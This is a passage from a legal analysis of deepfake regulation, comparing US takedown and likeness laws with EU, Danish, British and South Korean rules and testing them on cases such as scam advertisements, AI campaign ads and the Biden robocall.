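On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. Courthouse News reported that he relied only on that ground and found that no part of the statute could survive separately. A state law that orders a platform to remove other people's posts treats the platform as the publisher of those posts, which Section 230 forbids. MLex's *California election deepfake law permanently blocked by US judge* (2025) reported a final judgment for X Corp. and the video platform Rumble on August 20. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) granted Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert their own permanent injunction.

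The ruling does not threaten the two federal systems, because Congress can make exceptions to Section 230. The NO FAKES Act does so expressly by classifying itself as an intellectual property law, a category that Section 230 does not limit. The Ninth Circuit could still address free speech in California's appeal. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the challengers argue that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment because it leads platforms such as Rumble to censor too much.

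### Evidence on wrongful removal

No platform appears to have published figures on TAKE IT DOWN requests. The Act does not require platforms to publish them, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published the day the takedown duty took effect, urged companies to include them in their regular transparency reports by the end of 2026. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether false requests are common.

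Most of the available evidence comes from copyright. In the best-known study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample drawn from more than 100 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, and nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. Software generated most of these requests, so the figures may not apply to complaints by individuals about images of themselves.

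Few people contest removals even when they can. In the second half of 2025, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, received 1,213 copyright notices and removed some content in response to about 930 of them (76.8 percent). It received two counter-notices and restored the content in both cases. Nearly all the removals may have been correct. Posters may also not have known how to object, or not have thought a short clip was worth a legal dispute. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but the NO FAKES Act's notary requirement would make counter-notices even rarer.

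An experiment on X shows how strongly legal risk affects removals. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Michigan and their colleagues uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of people who do not exist. They reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

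The result supports both sides of the debate. X ignored what looked like urgent pleas from victims until a law gave it a reason to act. But it removed every image in the copyright group without catching that the complainants' identities were fictional. Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, thinks legal pressure is the part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act that could work, but warns that fast mandatory removal risks "collateral damage".

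### The case for speed

A slow remedy may do victims little good. A fake nude can spread to other sites while a court considers it, and a victim can be harmed even if an employer sees it only once. Victims also fear that the image will appear whenever somebody searches for their name, according to Techdirt. Techdirt criticizes the Act's short deadline but accepts that mandatory removal may ease that fear.

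Platforms have often been slow to act when no law required it. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined how people report intimate images on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. None of the seven gave a clear timeline for a decision or a way to ask follow-up questions. The paper cites a 2022 survey by the British charity Refuge, in which more than half of those who had reported intimate image abuse received no response, and 41 percent had reported the same content more than three times.

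Reporting is also painful for victims, who have to search for the images themselves, and those searches can raise the images' ranking in search results and recommendations. Under the 48-hour rule, victims must still report to each platform separately. The rule's duty to remove copies applies only to identical ones, so it does not cover a new fake made from the same photograph.

These facts justify removing sexual images before a hearing. A right to automatic restoration, like the one in copyright law, would let an abuser put a picture back by signing a form, and the victim would have to sue within two weeks to stop it. This argument is much weaker for a nonsexual parody. A singer who dislikes the guitar tax clip can answer it publicly, and a few more days online will rarely harm her the way a fake nude would.

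### Rules that would protect both sides

Some victims' advocates also worry about false takedown requests. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, considers the TAKE IT DOWN Act "highly susceptible to abuse" because it has no safeguards against false complaints.

Congress could add safeguards without lengthening the 48-hour deadline. It could require platforms to notify the poster after a removal and offer a prompt appeal to a human reviewer, with the image staying down during the appeal. It could also let platforms refuse requests to remove material on matters of public concern, which the criminal section already exempts. That would protect the treaty video but not a fake nude of a classmate. A penalty for deliberately false requests would discourage politicians and their staff from using the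 Act against critics. The penalty should not cover careless errors, as the one in NO FAKES does, because frightened victims might then hesitate to ask for help.

The NO FAKES Act should favor the poster more. Congress could require platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice unless the complainant sues, drop the notary requirement, and shorten the wait for political speech near an election. The most useful change for the guitar tax clip would be to extend the reasonable-belief clause to the exclusions. A platform that reasonably believed the clip was satire would then owe only the singer's actual damages if it lost, and those might be close to nothing for a joke about guitars. The change would not protect a fake investment pitch, because no platform could reasonably believe that it was satire.

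Better data would show which of these changes matters most. Techdirt suggests that platforms publish how many requests they receive, what share they reject, how quickly they act and how many removals they later reverse. Platforms would also need to report whether posters can appeal, since a platform that hears no appeals will have few reversals.

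## How do laws outside the United States draw the line?

European judges treat a speaker's freedom and the depicted person's private life as rights of equal weight and decide from the facts of each case which should give way, whereas American judges applying strict scrutiny presume that a restriction on speech is invalid. European legislatures can therefore restrict more deepfakes. The European Union now requires labels on many of them, Denmark plans to require consent, and England punishes people who make a sexual deepfake of an adult even if they never show it to anyone. South Korea bans realistic campaign deepfakes for 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled.

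### Private life against free expression

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every EU member. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, but a state may restrict it if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a listed aim such as protecting other people's reputation or rights, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Article 8 protects private life, which the European Court of Human Rights takes to include a person's image and reputation.

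When the two rights conflict, judges consider whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, and how that person has dealt with the press before. They also look at how the publisher obtained the image, and at the content, form and consequences of the publication. The European Court of Human Rights listed these factors in 2012, in rulings that included one on holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco.

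The leading case on satirical images is *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). In 1998 an artists' association in Vienna exhibited a painting by Otto Mühl of 34 public figures, naked and engaged in sexual acts. Mühl had painted the bodies and used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads. One figure was Walter Meischberger, a politician from the far-right Freedom Party. Austrian courts awarded him damages and barred the association from showing the painting again. The European Court of Human Rights held, by four votes to three, that this violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The majority reasoned that satire naturally exaggerates and distorts to provoke, so courts must take particular care when examining any interference with it. It also found that the painting did not even suggest that the scene was real and addressed Meischberger's public role,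 not his private life.

Like *Hustler v. Falwell*, the ruling therefore protects a parody that nobody could believe. In a German case closer to the problem of deepfakes, a business magazine had published a photomontage of Ron Sommer, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, sitting on a crumbling letter T. Sommer complained only that someone had stretched his face by about five percent, which readers could not detect. In 2005 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in his favor. It distinguished the obviously invented scene from the hidden change to his face, because readers assume that a photograph shows what a person really looks like. On that reasoning, a satirical script would not automatically protect a cloned voice that listeners took for the speaker's own.

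People who share a fake have some protection too. Before Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer named Sergey Salov handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10, which protects free expression, partly because Salov had not produced the forgery and no one had proved that he knew it was false.

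### The European Union's duty to disclose

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who makes a deepfake with an AI system in a professional capacity to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

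The duty does not cover personal use. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act does not apply to someone who makes deepfakes as a private hobby and spreads them on social media, unless they regularly earn money from it. Professional users face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. They do not have to label content they generated before August 2.

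An ordinary label must be visible or audible without special tools, so a professional user cannot rely on hidden data that the AI company embeds in the file. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", Article 50(4) still requires the maker to disclose it, but allows the maker to do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work.

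In guidelines dated July 20, the European Commission (2026) explained that a work is "evidently" satirical only if its nature is evident to the people who see it. Content that is "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience" needs the ordinary label. Makers should consider three things:

- whether the content has the typical style of its genre, such as irony or exaggeration
- whether the channel or venue is known for such work
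- what the audience expects

The Commission wants the lighter duty read strictly, because it leaves more room for deception. Its guidelines apply that duty to films with digital replicas of dead actors and, for example, to an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. The thriller with the dead detective could therefore carry its notice somewhere unobtrusive.

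This combines the two tests for satire that American courts and legislatures have to choose between. The Commission defines satirical works by their intention to criticize, but also requires that viewers recognize them as satire. A deadpan clip that briefly fools its audience meets the first condition but may fail the second. The lighter duty applies only to works whose genre is obvious but whose pictures or voices still seem real. A clip too absurd for anyone to believe, such as one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, is not a deepfake and needs no label.

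Satirists also have reason to object to the rule for works that both inform and entertain. The guidelines provide that the informative character of such works "should always prevail", so the ordinary label applies. Much political satire does both, and a comedy show that explains a budget through a synthetic finance minister could lose the lighter treatment because it also informs. The guidelines also reject the "average" viewer standard that the Commission uses for chatbots. If a maker can foresee that children or elderly people will see a clip, it may count as a deepfake because it would mislead them. This test is much harder on satirists than the American reasonable-viewer standard.

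People shown in deepfakes have the opposite complaint, that the labeling duty protects them too little. It exempts hobbyists, and swindlers will not add a label anyway. The guidelines also limit a maker's responsibility to the audience the maker could reasonably foresee, so makers do not have to plan for every repost.

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on June 10, 2026. Independent experts wrote it (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), and it sets out practical steps for marking and labeling. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply. The Commission interprets "evidently" in its guidelines, not in the Code, and courts could still read the word differently.

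### Denmark's right to one's own likeness

Labeling a deepfake as the AI Act requires does not make it lawful if it breaks another rule. Denmark wants to add such a rule by giving everyone control over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. The law is not yet in force. Its planned start moved from March 31 to July 1, 2026, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament only on October 8. B.T. reported in *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) that Stampe hopes it will take effect at New Year.

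The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), an earlier version that Denmark sent to Brussels, would forbid making a realistic imitation of a person available to the public without that person's consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death. A victim could win compensation without proving that the person who posted the imitation meant any harm, but a violation would not be a crime. Private copies and live impressions would remain lawful.

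An imitation is "realistic" if it is likely to be mistaken for a genuine depiction. The law probably wouldn't cover an imitation with neon green skin and pink eyes, but it might cover one with subtle fangs. The NO FAKES Act in the US Senate, by contrast, would cover a realistic face in an impossible scene.

The Danish draft exempts imitations that mainly express caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could "seriously jeopardise the rights or essential interests of others", such as their life, health, private life, reputation or property. The October bill keeps this structure, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

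Reputation is the difficult item on that list, because effective satire usually damages somebody's reputation. The draft reduces the problem by presuming that obvious satire and clearly marked imitations pose no such danger. The think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure whether their work is legal. A member of parliament raised that objection with the government in an October 2025 question, published in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025).

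Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and says courts must draw it. Someone once turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which the minister seemed to speak. Stampe told B.T. that this felt like a violation even if the clip ended with a satire notice or appeared on a satire page. A right to one's likeness protects people from that kind of violation, but the exemption would leave them without a remedy when the clip really is satire.

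Platforms would usually decide before any court did. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the draft mainly aims to make unauthorized imitations illegal content, so that people can use the removal procedures in the EU's Digital Services Act. That regulation gives posters more protection than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Platforms must tell posters why they removed something, and all but the smallest must offer a free appeal that is not decided by software alone. They must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often send clearly unfounded ones.

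In February 2026, the European Commission criticized Denmark's draft for using copyright law to protect faces and voices, since copyright exists to encourage creative work. It also noted that a deepfake with an AI Act label might no longer confuse anyone, and the person depicted would then lose the Danish protection. Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026) shares these concerns and recommends a general personality right instead. The labeling problem matters most to performers, because a song labeled as synthetic can still compete with the singer's own recordings.

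### British offenses for making intimate images

England and Wales criminalize both making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. Sharing one has been an offense since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offenses for intentionally creating a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, or asking someone else to create one. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker shared the image or wanted to cause distress. The maker has a defense if they reasonably believed that the person consented, or can prove a reasonable excuse.

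Ministers brought the creation offense into force in February 2026, soon after Grok began altering photographs on X to undress the people in them. The offense would have covered the Minnesota man who made sexual images of more than 80 women and apparently did not share them.

American law makes it hard to punish someone for making a deepfake and keeping it private, but under the European Convention on Human Rights a state may violate a victim's rights by not acting. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. Her mother burned the film before anyone watched it, and Swedish courts found that he had broken no law. The European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated Article 8, which protects private life, because its legal system gave the girl no effective remedy. The ruling makes a law against making private deepfakes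 much easier to defend, although it concerned a child and a real recording and does not settle what states owe an adult whose picture someone has faked.

The British offenses have no express exemption for satire or matters of public concern. The maker of a realistic sex video that mocked a president's treaty would have to persuade a court that satire was a reasonable excuse. The offenses would not cover Mühl's painting, because it does not look like a photograph or film.

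In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools, and in January ministers said they would put it in the Crime and Policing Bill. They said it would target tools designed for nudification, which is narrower than Minnesota's HF 1606. The European Parliament voted in June 2026 to ban AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes (Kammer, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*, 2026). The EU ban applies to images of identifiable people made without their consent, according to Mladina's *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026), whereas HF 1606 has no exception for consent.

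### South Korea's ban before elections

South Korea amended its Public Official Election Act in December 2023. For the 90 days before an election, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Outside that period, a campaign deepfake is lawful if it carries a notice that it is synthetic.

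South Korea's ban avoids several problems that led courts to strike down American election laws. It does not favor one side, because it covers flattering deepfakes as well as hostile ones. It covers even a candidate's own avatar, such as the "AI Yoon" that Yoon Suk Yeol's team used to answer voters' questions in the 2022 presidential race. Nobody has to guess whether a clip is likely to harm a candidate. But the ban reaches far more speech than California's AB 2839 did, with no exemption for satire and no way to comply by adding a label. Its main limit is that it applies only to deepfakes used "for campaigning". Korean election law does not count simply expressing an opinion about an election as campaigning, which leaves satirists some room, though it is hard to know how much.

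Korean authorities can also remove political satire under other rules. In February 2024 the communications standards regulator ordered platforms to block a video in which Yoon, by then president, seemed to confess to ruining the country. Its maker had edited it from a real campaign speech without using AI. The confession was described as imaginary in the original title, but copies spread without that title.

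### The Harris parody under each law

Christopher Kohls posted his mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris 102 days before the 2024 election, so under South Korean law the labeling rule would have applied then. The ban would have begun on August 7.

| Law | Kohls's post, titled as a parody | Elon Musk's repost without the title |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Needs a disclosure if Kohls posts professionally, probably of the lighter kind | No duty, because Musk did not make the video |
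| Danish draft | Probably lawful as satire | Probably lawful, unless a court finds seriously harmful misinformation |
| British intimate image offenses | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea, before August 7 | Needs a notice that it is synthetic | Needs the same notice |
| South Korea, from August 7 | A crime if it counts as campaigning | A crime if it counts as campaigning |

The EU's lighter labeling duty has a weakness when videos are reposted. The word "parody" in a title does not tell viewers that the voice is artificial, so Kohls might have had to add a phrase such as "AI voice". To protect the joke, he could probably have put the phrase beside the video, but it would then have disappeared when Musk reposted the clip to a far larger audience. An ordinary label inside the video would have survived. X would have had a separate duty under the Digital Services Act, which requires the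 largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and lists marking deepfakes as one way to do so.

A Danish court would look at how clearly the clip was satire and whether its content could have happened, not at what Musk intended. A vice president calling herself a "diversity hire" is a strong clue that it was satire. If the script had been plausible, the missing title could have decided the case.

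British law has an older rule that can apply to other election deepfakes. It is an offense to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result, unless the publisher reasonably believed it. In 2010 a court used that rule to remove Phil Woolas, a Labour member of parliament, over leaflets about his opponent. A fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe would be an obvious case, but the Harris parody would not, because its jokes are not factual claims about her conduct.

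### Evidence on harm

It is too early to tell whether the narrower exemptions in these laws reduce harm. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has applied only since August 2026, and the Danish law is not yet in force. England's creation offense is less than a year old, and the number of prosecutions would not measure how many images people decided not to make.

South Korea has the longest record and the narrowest exemption. Its election commission acted against 388 deepfake posts around the April 2024 parliamentary election and 10,510 around the June 2025 presidential election. The increase does not prove that the ban failed, because generating tools improved quickly between the two elections and the commission may have searched harder. The figures also can't show how many of the posts were jokes, how many voters they misled, or what would have happened under a labeling rule. Measuring the ban's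 effect on voters would require surveys of what they believed, in South Korea and in a similar country without a ban.

The Danish government drafted its law without waiting for such evidence. The October 2025 parliamentary question also asked whether it had documented any concrete case in which a deepfake threatened Danish democracy. In the draft, the government argues instead that the technology is new, that the public has little experience of it, and that the potential for damage is correspondingly large. A similar argument failed in California and Hawaii. The European Court of Human Rights may accept it, because the court gives governments some latitude in deciding what is necessary. If the Danish law takes effect, researchers could compare Denmark with Sweden, which has the same EU labeling duty but no equivalent of the new right.

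## Do the exemptions let harmful impersonation through?

Exemptions let some harmful impersonation through, but less than their wording suggests, because each one limits only the statute that contains it. A scammer who puts the word "parody" on a fake advertisement may escape a likeness law and still go to prison for fraud. Victims more often lack a remedy because nobody can find the impersonator, a federal statute protects whoever spread the fake, or no law covers it. The exemptions mainly let through campaign videos that show an opponent saying things they never said, because the makers can sincerely claim to be criticizing the opponent.

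### Claims that the exemptions leave intact

Several older claims apply whatever software made the fake, and none of them depends on a list of exempt genres.

| Claim | What someone must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wire fraud | A scheme to take money or property through a material lie, with intent to defraud, using a phone line or the internet | Only federal prosecutors can bring the charge |
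| Defamation | A false statement of fact that injures a living person's reputation, and fault by the speaker | Viewers must take the fake as fact, and suits take years |
| False endorsement | Commercial use of an identity that is likely to confuse consumers about sponsorship | It does not cover political or purely personal impersonation |
| Impersonating a federal official | Pretending to be an official, and then acting as one or obtaining something of value | Candidates, celebrities and state officials need other laws |
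| Online impersonation (California) | Credible impersonation of a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone | An openly labeled imitation does not qualify |

The ban on impersonating officials has the strongest constitutional support of the five after fraud. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, filed in support of California in *Kohls v. Bonta*, cites two rulings that upheld the ban, one from the Ninth Circuit under intermediate scrutiny and one from the Seventh Circuit under strict scrutiny.

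### A fake investment advertisement marked "parody"

Suppose an online advertisement shows a deepfake of a film star promising that a trading app will double people's money, with the word "parody" in small gray letters at the bottom. The ad links to a page that accepts deposits.

This is wire fraud if the people behind it intend to keep the deposits. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone fell for it, because the scheme itself is the crime. The makers might cite the label as evidence that they did not intend to deceive, but a working payment page is strong evidence that they did. The FTC, which enforces the federal law on deceptive advertising, judges an advertisement by its overall impression on reasonable consumers, so small print does not excuse a false headline.

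The exemptions in likeness laws do not protect the advertiser either. A swindle is not "bona fide" parody under the NO FAKES Act, and New York's and California's statutes on living people apply because the video is an advertisement. The film star could therefore sue under these laws. The investors could not, because a likeness right belongs to the person shown. Their claim would be for fraud.

The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20 percent more than the year before. That total includes plenty of fraud that needs no AI, such as text messages about unpaid road tolls. The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count AI-related scams separately. Victims filed 22,364 such complaints and lost $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake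 videos of public figures among the methods the FBI described.

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI total. According to SecureWorld's *FBI*, this is less than 8 percent of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to all investment fraud, and the FBI counts AI only when victims recognize and report it. The true AI figure is therefore probably higher. No agency appears to count how many of the advertisements carried a parody label. A scammer has little reason to add one, since it might put off buyers and is useful only as a defense in court.

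Most scammers who run deepfake advertisements are never held to account. Many work from abroad under false names and move the money before the victim complains. Victims could instead sue the platform that sold the advertising space, but Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for paid advertisements, as it does for ordinary posts.

Two rulings have weakened that protection. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the newscaster Karen Hepp sued over a dating advertisement on Facebook that used her photograph. The Third Circuit let her publicity claim proceed because Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, which the court held to include state likeness rights. The Ninth Circuit limits that exception to federal intellectual property law, so the film star's chances would depend on where the case was heard. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused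 to dismiss the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's suit over scam advertisements that used his likeness, because Meta's own advertising tools might have helped create them.

### A campaign video with an invented monologue

In the 2026 Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which a synthetic version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied that the people behind such ads were "lying about a candidate in this race" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

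A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video with intent to deceive and publish it within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law has no satire exemption, but Paxton's campaign would not need one. It could run such an ad earlier in the fall, or argue that a video of a grown man with a crayon would not deceive anyone. Prosecutors also have reason to doubt that the law would survive a challenge, because in 2024 the state's highest criminal court struck down a clause in the same section that punished people for misrepresenting the source of a campaign message. The Texas Tribune (2026) described the state of AI political advertising as a "free-for-all", and a newer bill requiring disclosure of AI in political ads stalled in the Texas Senate.

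Defamation law offers a better test of what is wrong with the ad. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson complained that a journalist had attributed invented quotations to him. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing someone's words amounts to a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters their meaning. The Senate Republicans' deepfake of Talarico would not count as a knowing falsehood under that rule because, as PolitiFact found, the posts he reads in it are real. But in Paxton's ad, Talarico delivers a monologue that someone else wrote. To win a defamation claim, he would have to prove that the ad attributed to him views he does not hold, that viewers believed he had said the words, and that the ad injured his reputation. If most viewers recognized the video as AI, the claim would fail, even though the ad might still have changed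 some votes.

Federal election law bars a candidate from fraudulently speaking on behalf of another candidate in a damaging way. EPIC cites it as proof that Congress already recognizes this harm, and the FEC confirmed in 2024 that the rule applies whatever technology the candidate uses. The rule would fit a fake that posed as Talarico's own video, but an ad that names Paxton's campaign as its sponsor does not pretend to come from Talarico's. The rule also applies only to candidates and their agents, so it would not normally cover an independent group such as Citizens for Sanity, which posted its own AI videos of Talarico in June.

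Getting the ad off the air would be even harder. Federal communications law forbids television stations to censor a candidate's own ad, and the Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations are therefore immune from defamation suits over what the candidate says. Online platforms may remove such ads, but Section 230 usually protects them from liability if they don't.

The NO FAKES Act would give Talarico a claim over the use of his face and voice, but its exemption for "bona fide" criticism could defeat that claim. Paxton's campaign would argue that the ad criticized Talarico's views on religion and gender, and the criticism might well be sincere even though the quotation was fabricated. A court could hold that inventing an opponent's words is not criticism of anything the opponent said, but the bill does not require that reading.

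Such ads were common in 2026. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, according to a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, cited in Deck (2026). That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI, Rogelberg reported.

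These figures cover more than deepfakes. Some of the ads used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and most states would not require a label on that. For an earlier count from September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers found ads by following news reports, looking for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. Searching for disclaimers makes labeled ads easier to find, so the real share without a label is probably higher. In that count, 69 percent of the ads and 78 percent of the spending had no disclaimer, which suggests that more expensive ads were less likely to carry one.

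Nobody has published a count of how many unlabeled ads broke a law. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state legislation. Federal law does not require disclosure, and the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) lists disclaimer rules as the most common of several types of state law. Oregon may provide an early test. OPB (2026) reported in July that state officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who had already lost a Republican congressional primary, broke a two-year-old disclosure law with a series of AI videos on social media.

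### Satire reposted without its context

Suppose the comedian with the guitar tax clip labels it as satire, and a stranger reposts it without the label. The comedian keeps the protection of satire, so the singer would have to pursue the stranger.

Under the current text of the NO FAKES Act, the stranger would be liable only if they knew the clip was fake. New York's and California's likeness laws would probably not apply to the post.

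Defamation law does not fully fill the gap. Someone who repeats a defamatory statement is normally as liable as the person who first made it, but Section 230 protects "users" of online services as well as the services themselves. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article to internet discussion groups could not be sued for defamation over it. New Hampshire's highest court reached the same result for people who had retweeted a post. The stranger would be responsible only for their own words, such as a caption calling the clip leaked footage, and reposting it without comment or with a laughing emoji adds nothing false.

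The same reasoning would probably protect reposters from state election deepfake laws. The NO FAKES Act would remove this protection for replicas if Congress passed it. Without that change, the singer may have nobody to sue over a clip that has misled many people, because the comedian was joking and both the stranger and the platform are immune. A satire exemption contributes little to this result, since repealing it would make only the comedian easier to sue.

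### A documentary-style clip of an invented event

A two-minute clip imitates a television documentary, with grainy footage, a calm narrator and a caption with a date. It shows a synthetic version of a living mayor accepting an envelope of cash from a developer in 1998, an event that never happened.

The mayor has a strong defamation claim, because the clip makes a specific, checkable accusation and its maker knew it was false. The documentary exclusion in the NO FAKES Act would not protect the maker, because the clip gives the false impression of being an authentic recording. In Tennessee, the mayor would have to prove that the maker intended that impression, and the fake date and film grain would help.

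The outcome is less certain if the invented event is flattering. If the clip shows the mayor marching in a famous civil rights protest that she never attended, it does not injure her reputation, so she cannot sue for defamation. Many states allow false light claims over publicity that is highly offensive and knowingly false, but others, including Texas and Minnesota, do not. New York has a precedent in *Spahn v. Julian Messner* (1967), in which the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn stopped a children's biography that invented dialogue, dramatized events and exaggerated his heroism in the war. The court required proof that the publisher knew the material was false or was reckless about whether it was.

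*Spahn* is hard to reconcile with the freedom that courts have since given dramas such as *Feud*. The difference may be that a children's biography is presented as true, while viewers of a miniseries expect invented scenes. The documentary exclusion in the federal bill draws a similar distinction, so an invented scene has more protection in a film that discloses its method than when it is cut out and posted alone.

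Likeness laws do not apply to fake videos that show no identifiable person, and no individual can sue over them for defamation. In October 2024, for example, a viral video appeared to show someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. US intelligence agencies concluded that Russians had faked it, according to an NBC News report that EPIC cites. California's AB 2839 covered fake depictions of ballots, and no exemption protected the makers, but an injunction from a California court would not have deterred them.

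### A chatbot that imitates a private person in text

A man gives a chatbot his former girlfriend's name and years of her text messages so that it writes like her. The NO FAKES Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would not apply, because it covers only a person's "voice or visual likeness", and "voice" there plainly means sound. It still would not apply if he put a genuine photograph of her beside the chat window, because the photograph is not computer-generated. The bill would cover the chatbot if he added a clone of her speaking voice and made it public.

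Older likeness laws, including New York's, do protect names. Under the New York statute, a company that charged for access to the chatbot using the woman's name could be liable even if the chatbot produced only text. The statute would not cover the man if he made no money and did no advertising.

How he uses the chatbot matters more than how it was made. If he uses it to message her coworkers while posing as her, he may be guilty of online impersonation. California's law requires that another person would reasonably believe the messages came from her and that he acted to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. She can also sue under it. Texas treats similar conduct as a felony, and in 2016 a state appeals court upheld its law against a First Amendment challenge. These statutes apply to text because they were written for fake profiles and messages, long before chatbots could write convincingly.

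If the man keeps the chatbot to himself, he deceives no one and publishes nothing. The woman might find this disturbing, but American law offers her very little protection unless he obtained the messages illegally or uses the chatbot to harass her.

A public chatbot that openly imitates a private person falls between these two situations. In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that a Character.AI user had made a chatbot using the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who had been murdered in 2006. The company removed it after he complained publicly. He would have had trouble forcing the company to do so, because defamation law does not protect the dead and a label told users they were talking to an AI. A living victim would have a similar difficulty if the chatbot invented a confession. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked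 to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had been warned of errors and did not believe it.

This is the only one of the five examples in which the main likeness bill fails because of its definition. The bill doesn't cover this example at all, so the failure isn't due to an exemption.

### What happened to the maker of the Biden robocall

The robocalls that imitated Joe Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary are a good test of enforcement because the usual obstacles were missing. Steve Kramer, a New Orleans political consultant who had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, admitted responsibility. Phone companies delivered the recording in nearly 10,000 calls two days before the vote, with a false caller ID that pointed to a prominent local Democrat.

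| Proceeding | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission, August 2024 | Caller ID rules | Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million |
| Federal Communications Commission, September 2024 | Federal ban on deceptive caller ID | $6 million fine against Kramer |
| State criminal trial, June 2025 | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts |
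| Voters' federal lawsuit, November 2025 | Voting Rights Act, federal robocall law and two state election laws | $7,500 for each of three voters, and a nationwide injunction |

Kramer won his criminal trial without a satire exemption. He told jurors he made the calls to warn people about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not authorized. Juries do not explain acquittals, so we cannot tell which argument worked.

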